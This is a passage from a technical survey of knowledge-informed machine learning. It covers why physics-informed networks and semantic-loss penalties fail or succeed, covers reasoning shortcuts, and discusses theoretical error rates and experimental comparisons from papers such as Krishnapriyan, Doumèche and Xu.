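The ordinary networks matched the boundary conditions but failed to reproduce the wave after a certain time. In gradual training, the network first learns the equation with a small β, where training works. Training then continues from those weights with a slightly larger β, and so on up to the target. Both columns use the same network design, so the ordinary networks could also have represented the solution, but their training failed to find it.

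Krishnapriyan and colleagues also plotted the loss around the trained weights. The surface was smooth for β = 1 and became irregular as β grew, with the network stuck in a local minimum where the loss was still high. The plot covers only two of thousands of directions, so the success of gradual training is stronger evidence. Changing λ did not solve the problem. A smaller λ made the surface smoother, but the equation then had little effect on training, and at β = 30 the error stayed high for every λ they tried.

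Part of the difficulty comes from the derivatives in the residual. A tiny ripple in u can have a steep slope, and so a large residual. By one estimate, on a grid of N points this sensitivity grows as (βN)² for convection and as N⁴ for equations with second derivatives. This makes the loss far steeper in some directions than in others, so a step small enough for the steep directions makes little progress in the flat ones.

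Their other remedy was to train the model on one short time interval after another, using its prediction at the end of each interval as the starting condition for the next. For a substance that spreads while it multiplies, this reduced the error from 93.5% to 2.4%. For convection with β = 30, the error fell less, from 73.8% to 10.5%.

### Gradients of very different sizes

In the convection experiments, the networks fitted the boundary conditions but went wrong elsewhere. Wang, Teng and Perdikaris (2020) found nearly the opposite problem in *Understanding and mitigating gradient pathologies in Physics-informed neural networks*. They trained a network on the Helmholtz equation, which describes steady waves, inside a square with known values at the edges. After 40,000 steps, the error was 15.7% and the network fitted the edges poorly. The gradient from the boundary values was close to zero,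 while the gradient from the equation's residual was much larger, so the network was learning to satisfy the equation without settling on the one solution that matches the edges.

The imbalance also comes from differentiation. The second derivative of sin(Cx) is −C² sin(Cx), so a small relative error in the wave becomes a residual about C² times as large. The gradient of the squared residual contains that factor twice. Wang and colleagues derived an upper limit on this gradient that grows as C⁴ (10,000 when C = 10), whereas the limit for the boundary term doesn't depend on C.

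One remedy is to adjust the weight of the boundary term during training. The method divides the largest entry in the residual's gradient by the average size of the entries in the boundary gradient, then moves the weight 90% of the way to the result. If these numbers are 5 and 0.05, the target is 100, and a weight of 1 becomes 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 100 = 90.1. This reduced the error to 1.27%, and a redesigned network reduced it further to 0.37%.

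Reweighting can strengthen a loss term that is too weak to affect training, but it can't stop two terms' gradients from pointing in opposite directions, because a weight changes only a gradient's length. Luo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write in *Mitigating Gradient Pathology in PINNs through Aligned Constraint* that adaptive weights still don't resolve this conflict and that hard constraints work only for simple shapes. Their method rewrites the terms that depend on the solution's values, rather than its derivatives, so that the gradients conflict less. It also adds a delay that helps training skip regions where the loss curves sharply. They report better stability and efficiency on complex problems.

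Some of the original failures now have good solutions. *Parameterized Physics-informed Neural Networks for Parameterized PDEs* (2024) uses a network designed for a family of equations with different coefficients. On a convection problem with β = 30, this network's error was 9.2%, compared with 57.3% for an ordinary physics-informed network.

### Empty satisfaction

The second equation that Krishnapriyan and colleagues tested describes a chemical reaction:

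∂u/∂t = ρu(1 − u)

If u is zero everywhere, both sides of the equation are zero, and so is the residual. In the true solution with ρ = 5, a point that starts at u = 0.1 reaches 0.94 after one unit of time. The trained network instead predicted values close to zero almost everywhere, and its error was 97.9%. This trivial solution satisfies the equation and violates only the starting values, which are a small part of the problem. Training the network on one stretch of time at a time reduced the error to 7.1%, probably because the starting values then matter more in each stretch.

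Logical rules have trivial solutions too. As in the raven example, a model can satisfy "A implies B" by never predicting A. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) tested this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They removed every label for the digit 6 and instead supplied the rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when turned upside down. The unlabelled training images were all sixes. The table shows the results on test images, in percent.

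| Method | All digits correct | Upside-down 6 not called a 9 | 6 recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 88.4 | 33.0 | 0.0 |
| Semantic loss | 76.1 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 60.5 | 99.6 | 7.8 |
| DeepStochLog | 97.0 | 35.0 | 97.7 |
| Matrix method | 96.7 | 77.7 | 92.3 |

With semantic loss, the network never called an upside-down 6 a 9, so it always satisfied the rule, but it didn't recognise a single 6. It was also less accurate overall than the network without the rule.

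A calculation shows why it is easier for training to lower the probability of "9" than to raise that of "6". The labelled images never include a 6, so training on them pushes the probability of "6" towards zero. Suppose the network gives "9" a probability of 0.6 for the upside-down image and "6" a probability of 0.01 for the original. The slopes of the semantic loss with respect to these probabilities are then 2.44 and −1.48, which are not very different in size. But training changes the raw scores behind the probabilities, and a probability near zero barely changes when its score does. With respect to the scores, the slopes are 0.59 and −0.015, so the rule pushes "9" down about 40 times as hard as it pushes "6" up.

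Takemura and Inoue had more success with a method that writes the rules as a matrix, in which each network output stands for one fact. They argue that this helps by forcing the network to give a definite answer. They conclude that the way training searches for a solution matters too, because NeurASP, another system with one output per fact, recognised none of the sixes. The matrix method was less reliable on other versions of the task, recognising 65.6% of nines when 9 was the missing digit and 42.4% of sixes in a different set of handwritten digits.

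### Outputs that can't express doubt

Semantic loss usually treats a model's outputs as independent. *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) argues that this makes models overconfident. Its example is a traffic light whose red and green lamps can't both be on. If the model gives red probability r and green probability g, the rule holds with probability 1 − rg.

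Suppose the model can't tell which lamp is on. A sensible answer is a 50% chance of only red and a 50% chance of only green, but independent outputs can't express this. With r = g = 0.5, there is a 25% chance that both are on, and the semantic loss is 0.29. The loss is zero only if r or g is exactly zero, so the penalty pushes the model to rule out one of the lamps without evidence.

van Krieken and colleagues proved a general version of this. Independent outputs reach zero semantic loss only if the model is certain about some of them, and those certain outputs guarantee the rule by themselves. The solutions are also often isolated from each other, so a model that has settled on the wrong one would have to break the rule on its way to another. A model with a separate probability for every combination of outputs has neither problem, but quickly becomes impractical as outputs are added.

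Faronius and Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, disagree, pointing out that the earlier analysis used only examples that satisfy the rule. In their own test, two MNIST images stood for the lamps, with 1 for on and 0 for off, and each pair was labeled only by whether the rule held. When the training data included violations, two independent networks learned to read the digits almost perfectly. Only one combination breaks the rule, so the label "violated" reveals that both digits are 1. When the data left out violations, the networks predicted "both off" for every pair.

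Faronius and Dos Martires note that the analysis doesn't apply when semantic loss is added to an ordinary data term, as it is in most informed machine learning. This limit is fair, since labels can correct a wrong choice. But the penalty on an unlabelled traffic light is still zero only if the model gives at least one lamp zero probability of being lit, so overconfidence remains a risk where labels are few.

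### Reasoning shortcuts

A model can also learn from both the rules and the labels and still misunderstand what it sees. This happens when the labels cover only a final answer, such as a sum, and the model must work out the intermediate concepts, such as the digits, by itself. In a task called MNIST-Half, a network sees pairs of digit images and learns from four kinds of sum:

- 0 + 0 = 0
- 0 + 1 = 1
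- 2 + 3 = 5
- 2 + 4 = 6

The first sum fixes the meaning of 0, and the second then fixes 1. The other two leave a choice. If the network reads every 2 as a 3, it can still get both sums right by reading 3 as 2 and 4 as 3. With digits limited to 0 to 4, three readings fit everything:

| Image | Correct reading | First shortcut | Second shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
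| 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 + 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 + 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 + 4 (not in training) | 7 | 5 | 3 |

More examples of the same four sums would not help, because all three readings have zero loss on them. The error appears only with a new combination, such as 3 + 4.

Adding the sum 0 + 2 = 2 removes both shortcuts, since it leaves only one way to read 2, and therefore 3 and 4. Takemura and Inoue tested whether adding such sums helps systems. The table gives the percentage of individual digits read correctly.

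| Training sums | Semantic loss | Matrix method | NeurASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original four | 19.1 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| With 0 + 2 | 19.1 | 68.3 | 97.4 |
| With 0 + 2 and 0 + 3 | 19.4 | 80.1 | 91.7 |
| With 0 + 2 and 0 + 4 | 23.2 | 81.8 | 99.4 |
| With all three | 27.1 | 99.5 | 99.3 |

The 41.1% in the first row is what a shortcut would score, because either shortcut reads only 0 and 1 correctly, and those digits make up about 41% of the test images. The results for semantic loss need a different explanation, because its 19.1% is about what a model would score by giving the same answer for every image. From the second row on, only the correct reading fits all the sums, so a low score there means training failed to fit them. DeepProbLog, a system that computes exact probabilities from logical rules, scored 0.2% in all five cases, which no reading that fits the sums could produce. These low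 scores look more like failed optimisation than the shortcuts to which Takemura and Inoue attribute them.

### What causes shortcuts, and what helps

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, trace shortcuts to the knowledge, the data, the training objective and the network's architecture. They count the possible shortcuts by counting the mappings from true concepts to predicted ones that give the correct label for every combination in the data, then subtracting one for the correct mapping. This leaves two shortcuts for MNIST-Half. For this count, they assume that the input determines the concepts and that the concepts determine the label.

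Training on complete data may not prevent shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues trained models on every possible pair of digits and kept 30 runs per method that fitted the sums almost perfectly. With semantic loss, 82.9% of the runs had learned a shortcut, and with Logic Tensor Networks all of them had. This happened because the architecture could process the two digits jointly, for example by treating a 3 differently depending on the digit beside it. When the architecture had to process each digit separately, no run learned a shortcut.

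Reading the digits separately stops working when the data are incomplete. In another test, the training data covered only 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs. Models that read the digits separately and were trained with semantic loss scored 99.3 out of 100 on the sums but 0.2 on the digits. Labeling some of the digits raised the digit score to 21.5, and adding a requirement to redraw the image from the network's concepts raised it to 61.5. Learning a second task with the same concepts can work better. In a small test with a few digit pairs, models trained on sums alone scored 0.0 on the digits, while models trained on both sums and products scored 99.8.

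If the data can't rule out a shortcut, a model should at least be unsure which interpretation is correct. Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) use this idea in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* to answer Faronius and Dos Martires, whose traffic-light test had no shortcuts. Van Krieken's team trained networks to classify whether two images, each a 0 or a 1, show different digits. The answer stays the same if a network reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0. All 20 runs learned the task, but 11 swapped the digits, and the networks were highly confident either way.

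A network that predicts each digit independently can't express the right doubt here, because giving each digit a 50% chance of being a 1 would also give a 50% chance of the wrong final answer. Van Krieken and colleagues proved that independent models can represent this kind of doubt only in very limited cases. A network with a separate probability for each pair of digits, trained to spread its belief over all the valid pairs, kept 99.7% accuracy on the final answer. Its calibration error, the gap between confidence and accuracy on the digits, was 6.6 points, compared with 55.0 for the independent network. But spreading belief reduced accuracy on the traffic-light task, where the digits can be learned from the data. There, the network read only 75.7% of the digits correctly, compared with 99.9% for the independent network.

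Shortcuts also occur outside digit tasks. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a car that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. It can learn to classify pedestrians as red lights and still stop every time. If the same concepts are reused in an ambulance that is allowed to ignore red lights in an emergency, it might fail to stop for pedestrians.

DeepProbLog guarantees that its predictions obey the rules, yet on real driving scenes with 21 concepts, such as "road clear", and four possible actions, it scored 71.4 out of 100 on the actions and only 39.4 on the concepts. Training it on concept labels as well raised the concept score to 60.5 but lowered the action score to 68.2. A developer who chose by action score would pick the version with the lower concept score.

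## What does theory say a penalty can gain or cost?

Even if training finds the model with the lowest loss, that model may be better or worse than one trained without the knowledge, depending on how accurate the knowledge is and how much data there is. Most of the theory is about estimating functions, but the main trade-off already appears in estimating a single number.

### Estimating a mean

Suppose a clinic wants to know the average effect μ of a drug on its patients. It has n noisy measurements, each with variance σ², and a guideline value g that is off by b, so g = μ + b. The clinic chooses the estimate m that minimises

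Σᵢ (yᵢ − m)² + λ(m − g)²

The minimum is at m = (nȳ + λg)/(n + λ), where ȳ is the average of the measurements. The guideline therefore counts as λ extra measurements that all came out at g. The expected squared error is

(nσ² + λ²b²) / (n + λ)²

The first part of the numerator comes from noise in the measurements and the second from the error in the guideline. The table gives the result for σ² = 4 and λ = 16.

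| Measurements | No penalty | Guideline exact | Off by 0.5 | Off by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 1.06 |
| 1,600 | 0.00250 | 0.00245 | 0.00248 | 0.00284 |

With 16 measurements, a guideline that is off by 0.5 halves the error, and one that is off by 2 more than quadruples it. With 1,600 measurements, the first guideline reduces the error by 1% and the second raises it by 14%.

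Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives the best weight, λ = σ²/b², and an error of σ²/(n + σ²/b²). So a guideline that is off by 0.5 helps at most as much as 16 extra measurements, and one that is off by 2 helps at most as much as one. At the best weight, the first guideline halves the error when there are 16 measurements but reduces it by only about 1% when there are 1,600.

With the best λ, the penalty never increases the expected error, but choosing that λ requires knowing b, which the clinic doesn't. If it keeps λ at 16 with 16 measurements, the penalty increases the expected error once b exceeds about 0.87. If it ignores its measurements and adopts the guideline, the squared error is b², which is an improvement only if b² is less than σ²/n. This means b must be below 0.5 with 16 measurements and below 0.05 with 1,600, so the more measurements the clinic has, the more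 accurate the guideline must be for strict enforcement to help.

The data term here is a sum, but most of the theory below uses an average. This divides everything by n, so the best knowledge weight becomes σ²/(nb²). On that scale, λ should shrink as the number of labels grows, unless the knowledge is exact.

### A physical law as kernel regression

*Physics-informed machine learning as a kernel method* (Doumèche, Bach and colleagues, 2024) works out the same trade-off for a whole function. The objective has the three parts described by von Rueden and colleagues: the average squared error on n labels, a penalty on rough functions, and λ times the squared residual of an equation. The equation must be linear, meaning that its terms contain the unknown function and its derivatives but no products of them. The drug and convection equations in the earlier sections are linear, but Burgers' equation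 and the tumour equation are not.

They proved that minimising this objective is a form of kernel regression, an older method with a well-developed theory. The kernel, a function K(x, x′), sets how strongly a label at x′ influences the prediction at x. The prediction is a weighted sum of kernel values, one for each labelled point. In ordinary kernel regression, the smoothness penalty determines the kernel. Here the knowledge term also helps determine it, so adding a law changes how far each label's influence extends. If the law requires the function to be constant and λ is large, a label at one end of the range affects predictions at the other end almost as much as those nearby.

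Existing theory then gives an upper bound on the expected squared error. Without constants, logarithms and one smaller term, it is

wS² + λE² + σ²N/n

Here w is the weight on the smoothness penalty and S measures the roughness of the true function. E is the modelling error, the size of the residual when we put the true function into the equation, and it plays the same role as b in the clinic's problem. N is the effective dimension, roughly the number of independent features of the function that the labels still have to determine. Raising λ lowers N, because the law determines some of those features, but it also raises λE².

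Finding how fast the error falls requires calculating N for the specific equation. Doumèche and colleagues calculated it for a function of one input and the law that its derivative is zero. If the law holds exactly, the squared error falls as n⁻¹, up to logarithmic factors. Without the law, the best possible rate for functions of this smoothness is n^(−2/3). Reducing the squared error tenfold therefore takes 10 times as many labels with the law and about 32 times as many without it.

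If the law is slightly wrong, the rate returns to n^(−2/3), but multiplied by E. A nearly correct law therefore still reduces the error, but by a proportion that does not grow with n. Achieving this requires a weight of λ = n^(−2/3)/E, which again depends on the unknown E. Doumèche and colleagues suggest choosing λ by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest.

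They checked the rates on simulated data with 10 to 10,000 labels. When the true function was the constant 1, the error fell as n^(−1.02). When it was 1 + 0.1|x|, which breaks the law mildly, the error fell as n^(−0.77). Both rates are at least as fast as the bound.

This law is far stronger than most, since assuming it reduces the problem to averaging the labels. For linear equations in general, Doumèche and colleagues proved only that suitable weights make the rate no worse than it would be without the law. They also found that the smoothness penalty is needed. Without it, the function that minimises the loss can be zero everywhere whatever the labels are, even with a very simple equation.

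### How many physics points are enough?

The penalty in that analysis covers every point in the region, but in practice training evaluates the equation at a finite number of collocation points. *Fast Learning Rates for Physics-Informed Kernel Methods* (Brogat-Motte, Bona-Pellissier and colleagues, 2026) studies the same kind of kernel regression with n labels and m collocation points, and finds that adding collocation points reduces the error up to a threshold. Beyond that threshold, the error falls at the same rate as if the equation held exactly everywhere, and only more labels reduce it further.

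They state their rates for the square root of the mean squared error, so we have to double the exponents to compare them with the rates above. For squared error, they become:

- below the threshold: n^(−1/2) × m^(−(1−r)/4)
- above the threshold: n^(−1/(1+α))

The threshold is about m = n^(2(1−α)/((1+α)(1−r))), where α and r lie between 0 and 1. A small α means the equation leaves little of the function undetermined, and a small r means physics points determine the rest quickly.

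One of their examples has inputs that wrap around like angles, and the physics points give the sum of the function's second derivatives in some of those inputs. This determines the function except for a part that depends only on the other inputs, so the equation in effect removes the inputs it covers from the problem. With four inputs and a smoothness of 5 (roughly the number of derivatives the function has), the squared error falls as n^(−0.71) without the equation, as n^(−0.83) if the equation covers two inputs, and as n⁻¹ if it covers all four. In simulations with four inputs, the error fell faster with each input that the equation covered, although the results varied a lot between runs.

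In a second example, the physics points give the function's slope in every direction. This leaves only a constant to determine from the labels, so α is 0 and the best rate is again n⁻¹. But with two inputs and a smoothness of 3, r is 1/2 and the threshold is n⁴ physics points. Below that threshold, halving the bound on the squared error takes 256 times as many physics points or four times as many labels.

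Brogat-Motte and colleagues also simulated this case, and the error levelled off as the number of physics points, m, grew. In theory, the value of m at which this happens should rise steeply with the number of labels, n, but in the simulations it was similar for different values of n. They attribute the difference to unknown constants in the rates. The formula is therefore a poor guide to how many physics points to use.

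The levelling off applies only to the predicted values. A user may also need accurate derivatives, which in a model of a molecule's energy, for example, give the forces on the atoms. The bound on the combined squared error of values and derivatives has an extra term, m^(−1/2), which labels cannot reduce. Correct physical information may also reduce accuracy in some settings. Brogat-Motte and colleagues cite work by Fisher and colleagues in which adding information about slopes sometimes made models with random features less accurate.

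### Soft penalties and wrong laws

Brogat-Motte and colleagues assume that the law is correct. *Complexity Dependent Error Rates for Physics-Informed Statistical Learning via the Small-Ball Method* (Marcondes, 2026) also covers wrong laws, for models that are weighted sums of q fixed functions. The sums that satisfy the equation with zero on its right-hand side have only k free coefficients.

Marcondes proved that a penalty for an exact law lowers the bound on the squared error from the order of q/n to the order of k/n, where q is the model's number of coefficients and k is the number the law leaves free. For example, a polynomial in position and time, with powers up to 9 in each, has 100 coefficients. Requiring it to satisfy the heat equation leaves 10 of them free, which reduces the bound tenfold.

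The penalty achieves the same bound as a hard constraint once λ is above a threshold that doesn't depend on n. So for these models, a soft penalty has no statistical disadvantage if the law is exact, and setting λ too high doesn't worsen the bound.

A wrong law also puts an upper limit on λ. The misfit is how far the squared residual of the best available model exceeds the smallest that any of the models could have. The penalty improves the bound only if the misfit is at most of the order of 1/n, which matches the clinic's condition that b² be less than σ²/n. For any fixed misfit, the law stops helping once there are enough data, and λ has to fall towards zero for the estimate to keep improving. If λ stays within its limits, the bound is never worse than it would be without the law. But the limits depend on the misfit, which the user can't observe directly.

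### Dependent data and nonlinear equations

The results so far assume that the labelled examples are independent. Measurements of a moving robot or a patient's pulse are not independent, because each state depends on the one before. A common remedy is to cut the sequence into blocks and treat the blocks as independent, which lowers the effective number of examples.

Scampicchio, Toso and colleagues (2025), in *Physics-informed learning under mixing*, avoided that loss. For a sequence of T observations, their bound on the squared error has a slow term, multiplied by a power of the modelling error, and a fast term that falls as 1/T. When the law is nearly correct, the slow term almost disappears and the rate is the same as for independent data. The dependence affects only how long the sequence must be before the bound applies. The proof covers elliptic equations, such as the equation for steady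 heat flow, and requires very smooth functions. It does not cover an exactly correct law, because the required λ grows without limit as the modelling error approaches zero.

They illustrated the result with a simulated one-wheeled robot that cannot slide sideways. A small neural network learned the robot's motion with and without a penalty on sideways velocity. Averaged over 20 sets of training data, the error fell as T^(−1.09) with the penalty and as T^(−0.68) without it. At these rates, ten times as much data divides the error by about 12 with the penalty and by about 5 without it. The experiment doesn't test the theorem, which doesn't cover the training of such a network, but it suggests that the benefit may extend beyond the cases the theorem covers.

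For nonlinear equations, *Understanding Generalization in Physics Informed Models through Affine Variety Dimensions* (Koshizuka and Sato, 2025) counts what the law leaves free differently. The models are also weighted sums of fixed functions. Substituting such a sum into a differential equation built from sums and products gives polynomial equations for the weights. For instance, if the only requirement on two weights is w₁w₂ = 0, the permitted pairs form two crossing lines, which have dimension one even though the plane containing them has dimension two. Koshizuka and Sato prove a bound that depends mainly on the dimension of the permitted set rather than on the number of weights.

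The bound has a second term, which depends on how many separate pieces and holes the permitted set has. This term is negligible for a linear equation. For a nonlinear one, Koshizuka and Sato's general limit on the number of pieces and holes grows exponentially with the number of weights. The second term can then be as large as the whole bound would be without any physics, so the bound guarantees a gain only for equations whose permitted set is much simpler than the worst case. The analysis also treats the law as a hard constraint and doesn't establish that a penalty would do as well.

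### Wide neural networks

Theory is harder for neural networks, because their outputs depend on their weights in a complicated way. *Informed Learning by Wide Neural Networks* (Yang and Ren, 2022) analyses networks with very many units per layer. The knowledge is a model g(x), which may be wrong, and the labels may be noisy. The loss weights the labels by 1 − λ and the knowledge by λ, where λ is between 0 and 1.

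Yang and Ren divide the inputs into small regions and prove that in each one, the trained network's output approaches the value with the lowest combined loss. In regions with labels, the knowledge acts as a regulariser, moving the output away from the labels, which can cancel some of their noise. In regions without labels, the knowledge takes their place and determines the output alone. They propose a separate weight for each role, because knowledge too crude to correct good labels may still be better than nothing where labels are missing.

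Their bound on the expected loss for new inputs is, apart from a small training error,

(1 − λ)Q_R + λQ_K + C √( (1 − λ)/√n + λ/√u )

Q_K is the knowledge imperfection, the error of a model that followed the knowledge exactly. Q_R is the corresponding error for the labels after the knowledge has regularised them. n is the number of labels, u is the number of unlabelled points in regions without labels, and C is a constant. Unlabelled points are usually easy to obtain, so a larger λ can shrink the last term with little extra effort, but it also brings in more of the error in the knowledge.

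Yang and Ren derive three cases from this bound. If the knowledge imperfection is below the target error, the network needs no labels. If it is above the target but the labels are good enough, a mixture works and needs fewer labels than training without knowledge. If both sources are too poor, the bound can't guarantee the target however many examples there are. For a target error of 0.1, their formulas give the following:

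| Knowledge imperfection | λ | Labels needed, compared with no knowledge | Highest label imperfection allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or less | 1 | None | Any |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 25% | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 0.25 | 56% | 0.13 |
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 81% | 0.11 |

According to this calculation, even poor knowledge saves some labels. But the calculation applies the target of 0.1 to (1 − λ)Q_R and λQ_K separately, so their sum can be nearly 0.2. A weighted average of two imperfections is never less than the smaller of the two, so in this bound knowledge can improve on the quality of the labels only by being better than they are or by reducing their noise.

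Yang and Ren tested the approach on a bowl-shaped function with ripples. Training used known upper and lower limits on the function at every point, and a hinge penalised outputs outside them. The penalty reduced test error, most of all when labels were few or noisy, and it helped more when the limits were closer together. With 400 noisy labels, tuning the second weight brought the error close to that with noise-free labels. This agrees with the idea that knowledge can correct noise, although the hinge breaks one of the theorem's assumptions.

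### Assumptions that real networks break

Yang and Ren require both losses to be strongly convex in the network's output, meaning that they curve upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount. A hinge doesn't meet this requirement, because it is flat wherever the rule holds and straight elsewhere. They also require layers far wider than those of any real network. With two inputs and regions of size 0.1, each layer would need 10²⁶ units, ignoring constants, though they acknowledge that much smaller networks work in practice. The constant C also grows with the width, so the bound is far too large to predict an actual error, and the percentages in the table are at best a rough guide to how the two imperfections trade off.

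Marcondes works with convex sets of models, in which the average of any two models is also in the set. Networks of a fixed size don't form such a set, because averaging the outputs of two of them generally gives a function that no single network of that size can produce. The theory does cover networks in which training changes only the last layer.

The penalty must also be convex, which rules out many of the logic penalties in the earlier sections. For the rule that ravens are black, the semantic loss is zero when both probabilities are 0 and when both are 1, but it is 0.29 when both are 0.5. A convex function cannot rise above zero between two points where it is zero. A hinge penalty on a trend, such as the rule that risk must not fall as blood pressure rises, is convex.

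The most important assumption is that training reaches the minimum. Brogat-Motte and colleagues use kernel regression, where the minimum can be found by solving a set of linear equations. Neural networks are trained by gradient descent instead, and *Physics-informed machine learning* (Doumèche, 2025) notes that adding physical knowledge often makes a model need more computation to train and harder to optimise. In the experiments of Krishnapriyan and colleagues, the convection equation was linear and exactly true, as most of these theorems require, but gradient descent still failed to reach the solution when the wave was fast.

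## Does the penalty improve accuracy, and is the knowledge the reason?

Adding a knowledge penalty often raises accuracy when labels are scarce, as theory predicts, and rarely does when they are plentiful. But the penalty may also let the model train on unlabelled data, make its predictions more confident or slow overfitting, and researchers usually spend extra time tuning it. Any of these could raise accuracy even if the knowledge were useless.

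### The comparisons needed

To find out whether the knowledge is responsible, researchers have to compare the penalised model with three others:

- the same model with λ = 0, which shows whether the penalty has any effect
- the same model with a generic regulariser that uses the same unlabelled data, which shows whether the effect depends on knowledge at all
- the same model with random or shuffled knowledge, which shows whether the content of the knowledge matters

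All the models need the same amount of tuning. Otherwise the method with the most attempts has an advantage.

Shuffled rules have the same number and form as the true rules but are attached to the wrong things, so "ravens are black" might become "flamingos are black". A model trained on shuffled rules may do badly just because false rules are harmful. The model trained on the true rules therefore has to be more accurate than both a model trained on shuffled rules and a model trained without rules.

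### Semantic loss with few labels

Xu and colleagues tested semantic loss on MNIST with the rule that each image belongs to exactly one class. They kept the labels on 100 or 1,000 training images and removed them from the other 49,000 or so. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly, averaged over ten runs.

| Training | 100 labels | 1,000 labels | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|
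| Labels only | 78.5 | 94.3 | 99.3 |
| Self-training | 72.6 | 87.4 | – |
| Entropy penalty | 96.3 | 98.3 | 99.4 |
| Semantic loss | 98.4 | 98.8 | 99.4 |

In self-training, the network regularly labels the images for which it predicts a class with more than 95% confidence, then trains on those labels as if they were true. The entropy penalty is a generic regulariser, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the predicted probability of class i. It is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when every class has the same probability.

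With 100 labels, semantic loss raised accuracy by 19.9 points and the entropy penalty raised it by 17.8, after the same amount of tuning. Both penalties are lower when the network confidently predicts one class for each unlabelled image. Images of the same digit tend to resemble each other, so a class boundary that cuts through a cluster of similar images leaves many predictions uncertain. Moving the boundary into a gap between clusters lowers both penalties and usually improves accuracy.

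Most of the gain therefore came from the unlabelled images, which the labels-only network was not trained on. The rule added little information, because the network's output layer already makes the class probabilities add up to one. Semantic loss still made fewer than half as many errors as the entropy penalty (1.6% versus 3.7%), but this may be due to the shape of its formula, since both penalties are lowest for the same confident answers.

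When all the training images were labeled, semantic loss made no difference. The network could fit nearly every training image, and a confident, correct prediction also satisfies the rule, so the penalty was almost always zero.

Xu and colleagues found the same pattern on two other datasets. On Fashion-MNIST, the penalty raised accuracy from 69.5% to 86.7% with 100 labels but made almost no difference with all the labels (89.9% without it, 89.8% with it). On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy from 77.1% to 81.8% with 4,000 labels and left it at about 91% with all of them, though these figures come from single runs. The gains with few labels may also be hard to reproduce in practice, because Xu and colleagues set aside 10,000 images for validation, and someone with only 100 labels couldn't tune a model so precisely.

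### Paths and rankings

Xu and colleagues also tried rules that are much harder to satisfy by chance. In one task, a network had to find the shortest path between two points on a 4 × 4 grid with some connections missing. It gave a yes-or-no answer for each of the 24 possible connections, and the rule required the chosen connections to form a path between the two points. In the other task, a network saw how a person ranked six kinds of sushi and had to predict how that person ranked four more. All the examples had labels. The table gives percentages on test data.

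| Task | Valid outputs | Fully correct outputs | Correct single answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paths, no penalty | 7.0 | 5.6 | 85.9 |
| Paths, semantic loss | 69.9 | 28.5 | 83.1 |
| Rankings, no penalty | 2.7 | 1.0 | 75.8 |
| Rankings, semantic loss | 55.3 | 13.6 | 72.4 |

The penalty made many more outputs valid and fully correct, but slightly fewer of the individual answers were right. This can happen if, for example, the network has narrowed the answer down to three equally likely paths, each with four connections and none in common. Each of these connections then has a one-third probability of being in the correct path, so the best answer for each one separately is "no". This output is never a path and always has four errors. If the network picks one of the paths instead, it is completely right a third of the time and has eight errors otherwise, for an average of 5.3 errors overall.

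The results fit this explanation. By the table's figures, an incorrect path had on average about 3.6 wrong connections without the penalty and 5.7 with it. Validity also rose more than correctness did, and only about 41% of the valid paths found with semantic loss were correct.

In the sushi task, the accuracy of single answers is almost meaningless. The network answers 16 questions of the form "is this sushi in this position?", and the correct answer is "yes" for only four of them. Answering "no" every time would score 75%, about the same as the network without the penalty. That network gets the whole ranking right 1.0% of the time, less than the 4.2% expected from picking one of the 24 possible rankings at random.

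Xu and colleagues didn't test a generic regulariser on these tasks, because they knew of no simple way to extend the entropy penalty to such rules. A penalty with no information about paths seems unlikely to raise the share of valid paths from 7% to 70%, so the knowledge was very likely the reason. But the comparison doesn't show that the knowledge had to be in the loss. A fairer comparison would be with the unpenalised network followed by a search for the most probable valid path. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) reports a similar contrast between easy and hard rules. Semantic loss barely changed performance on average, and the clearest gains were on sudoku.

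### Written requirements for driving models

In *ROAD-R*, Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022) tested models that label road users in video from a self-driving car. The 41 possible labels cover the type of road user, its action and its location. The team wrote 243 requirements, such as "a traffic light cannot be red and green at the same time", and kept only those that held for every label in the dataset.

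Six existing models broke at least one requirement in more than 90% of their predictions, but many of these violations may be missing labels rather than contradictions. Most predictions broke about two requirements, and a prediction with no labels breaks exactly two: that there must be a road user or traffic light, and that it must have a location unless it is a traffic light. However, all six models also labelled some traffic lights as both red and green.

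The team then retrained each model with a fuzzy-logic penalty. They scored the models by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how well a model finds and labels objects. Averaged over the six models, the score rose by 0.7 points with the Łukasiewicz version of the penalty and 0.2 with the product version, and barely changed with the Gödel version. None of the penalties significantly reduced the number of predictions that broke a requirement.

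Even the small gains are uncertain, because Giunchiglia and colleagues tried three values of λ for each penalty and reported the best result. If three runs differ only by chance, the best is expected to score about 0.85 standard deviations above the average. The models without a penalty did not get this boost.

Correcting the finished predictions worked much better for compliance, since it removed every violation. Changing as few labels as possible lowered the scores slightly, but a version that preferred to change the labels on which the model was less reliable kept the scores the same or raised them a little. In the best combination, the penalty accounted for nearly all the improvement in accuracy, raising the score from 30.78 to 31.78. The correction then raised it to 31.81 and made every prediction comply.

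In a follow-up, Stoian, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2024), in *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving*, varied the share of the training labels and kept λ fixed at 10:

| Labels used | No penalty | Gödel | Łukasiewicz | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24.5 | 26.3 | 26.2 | 24.5 |
| 20% | 26.8 | 30.8 | 29.1 | 27.0 |
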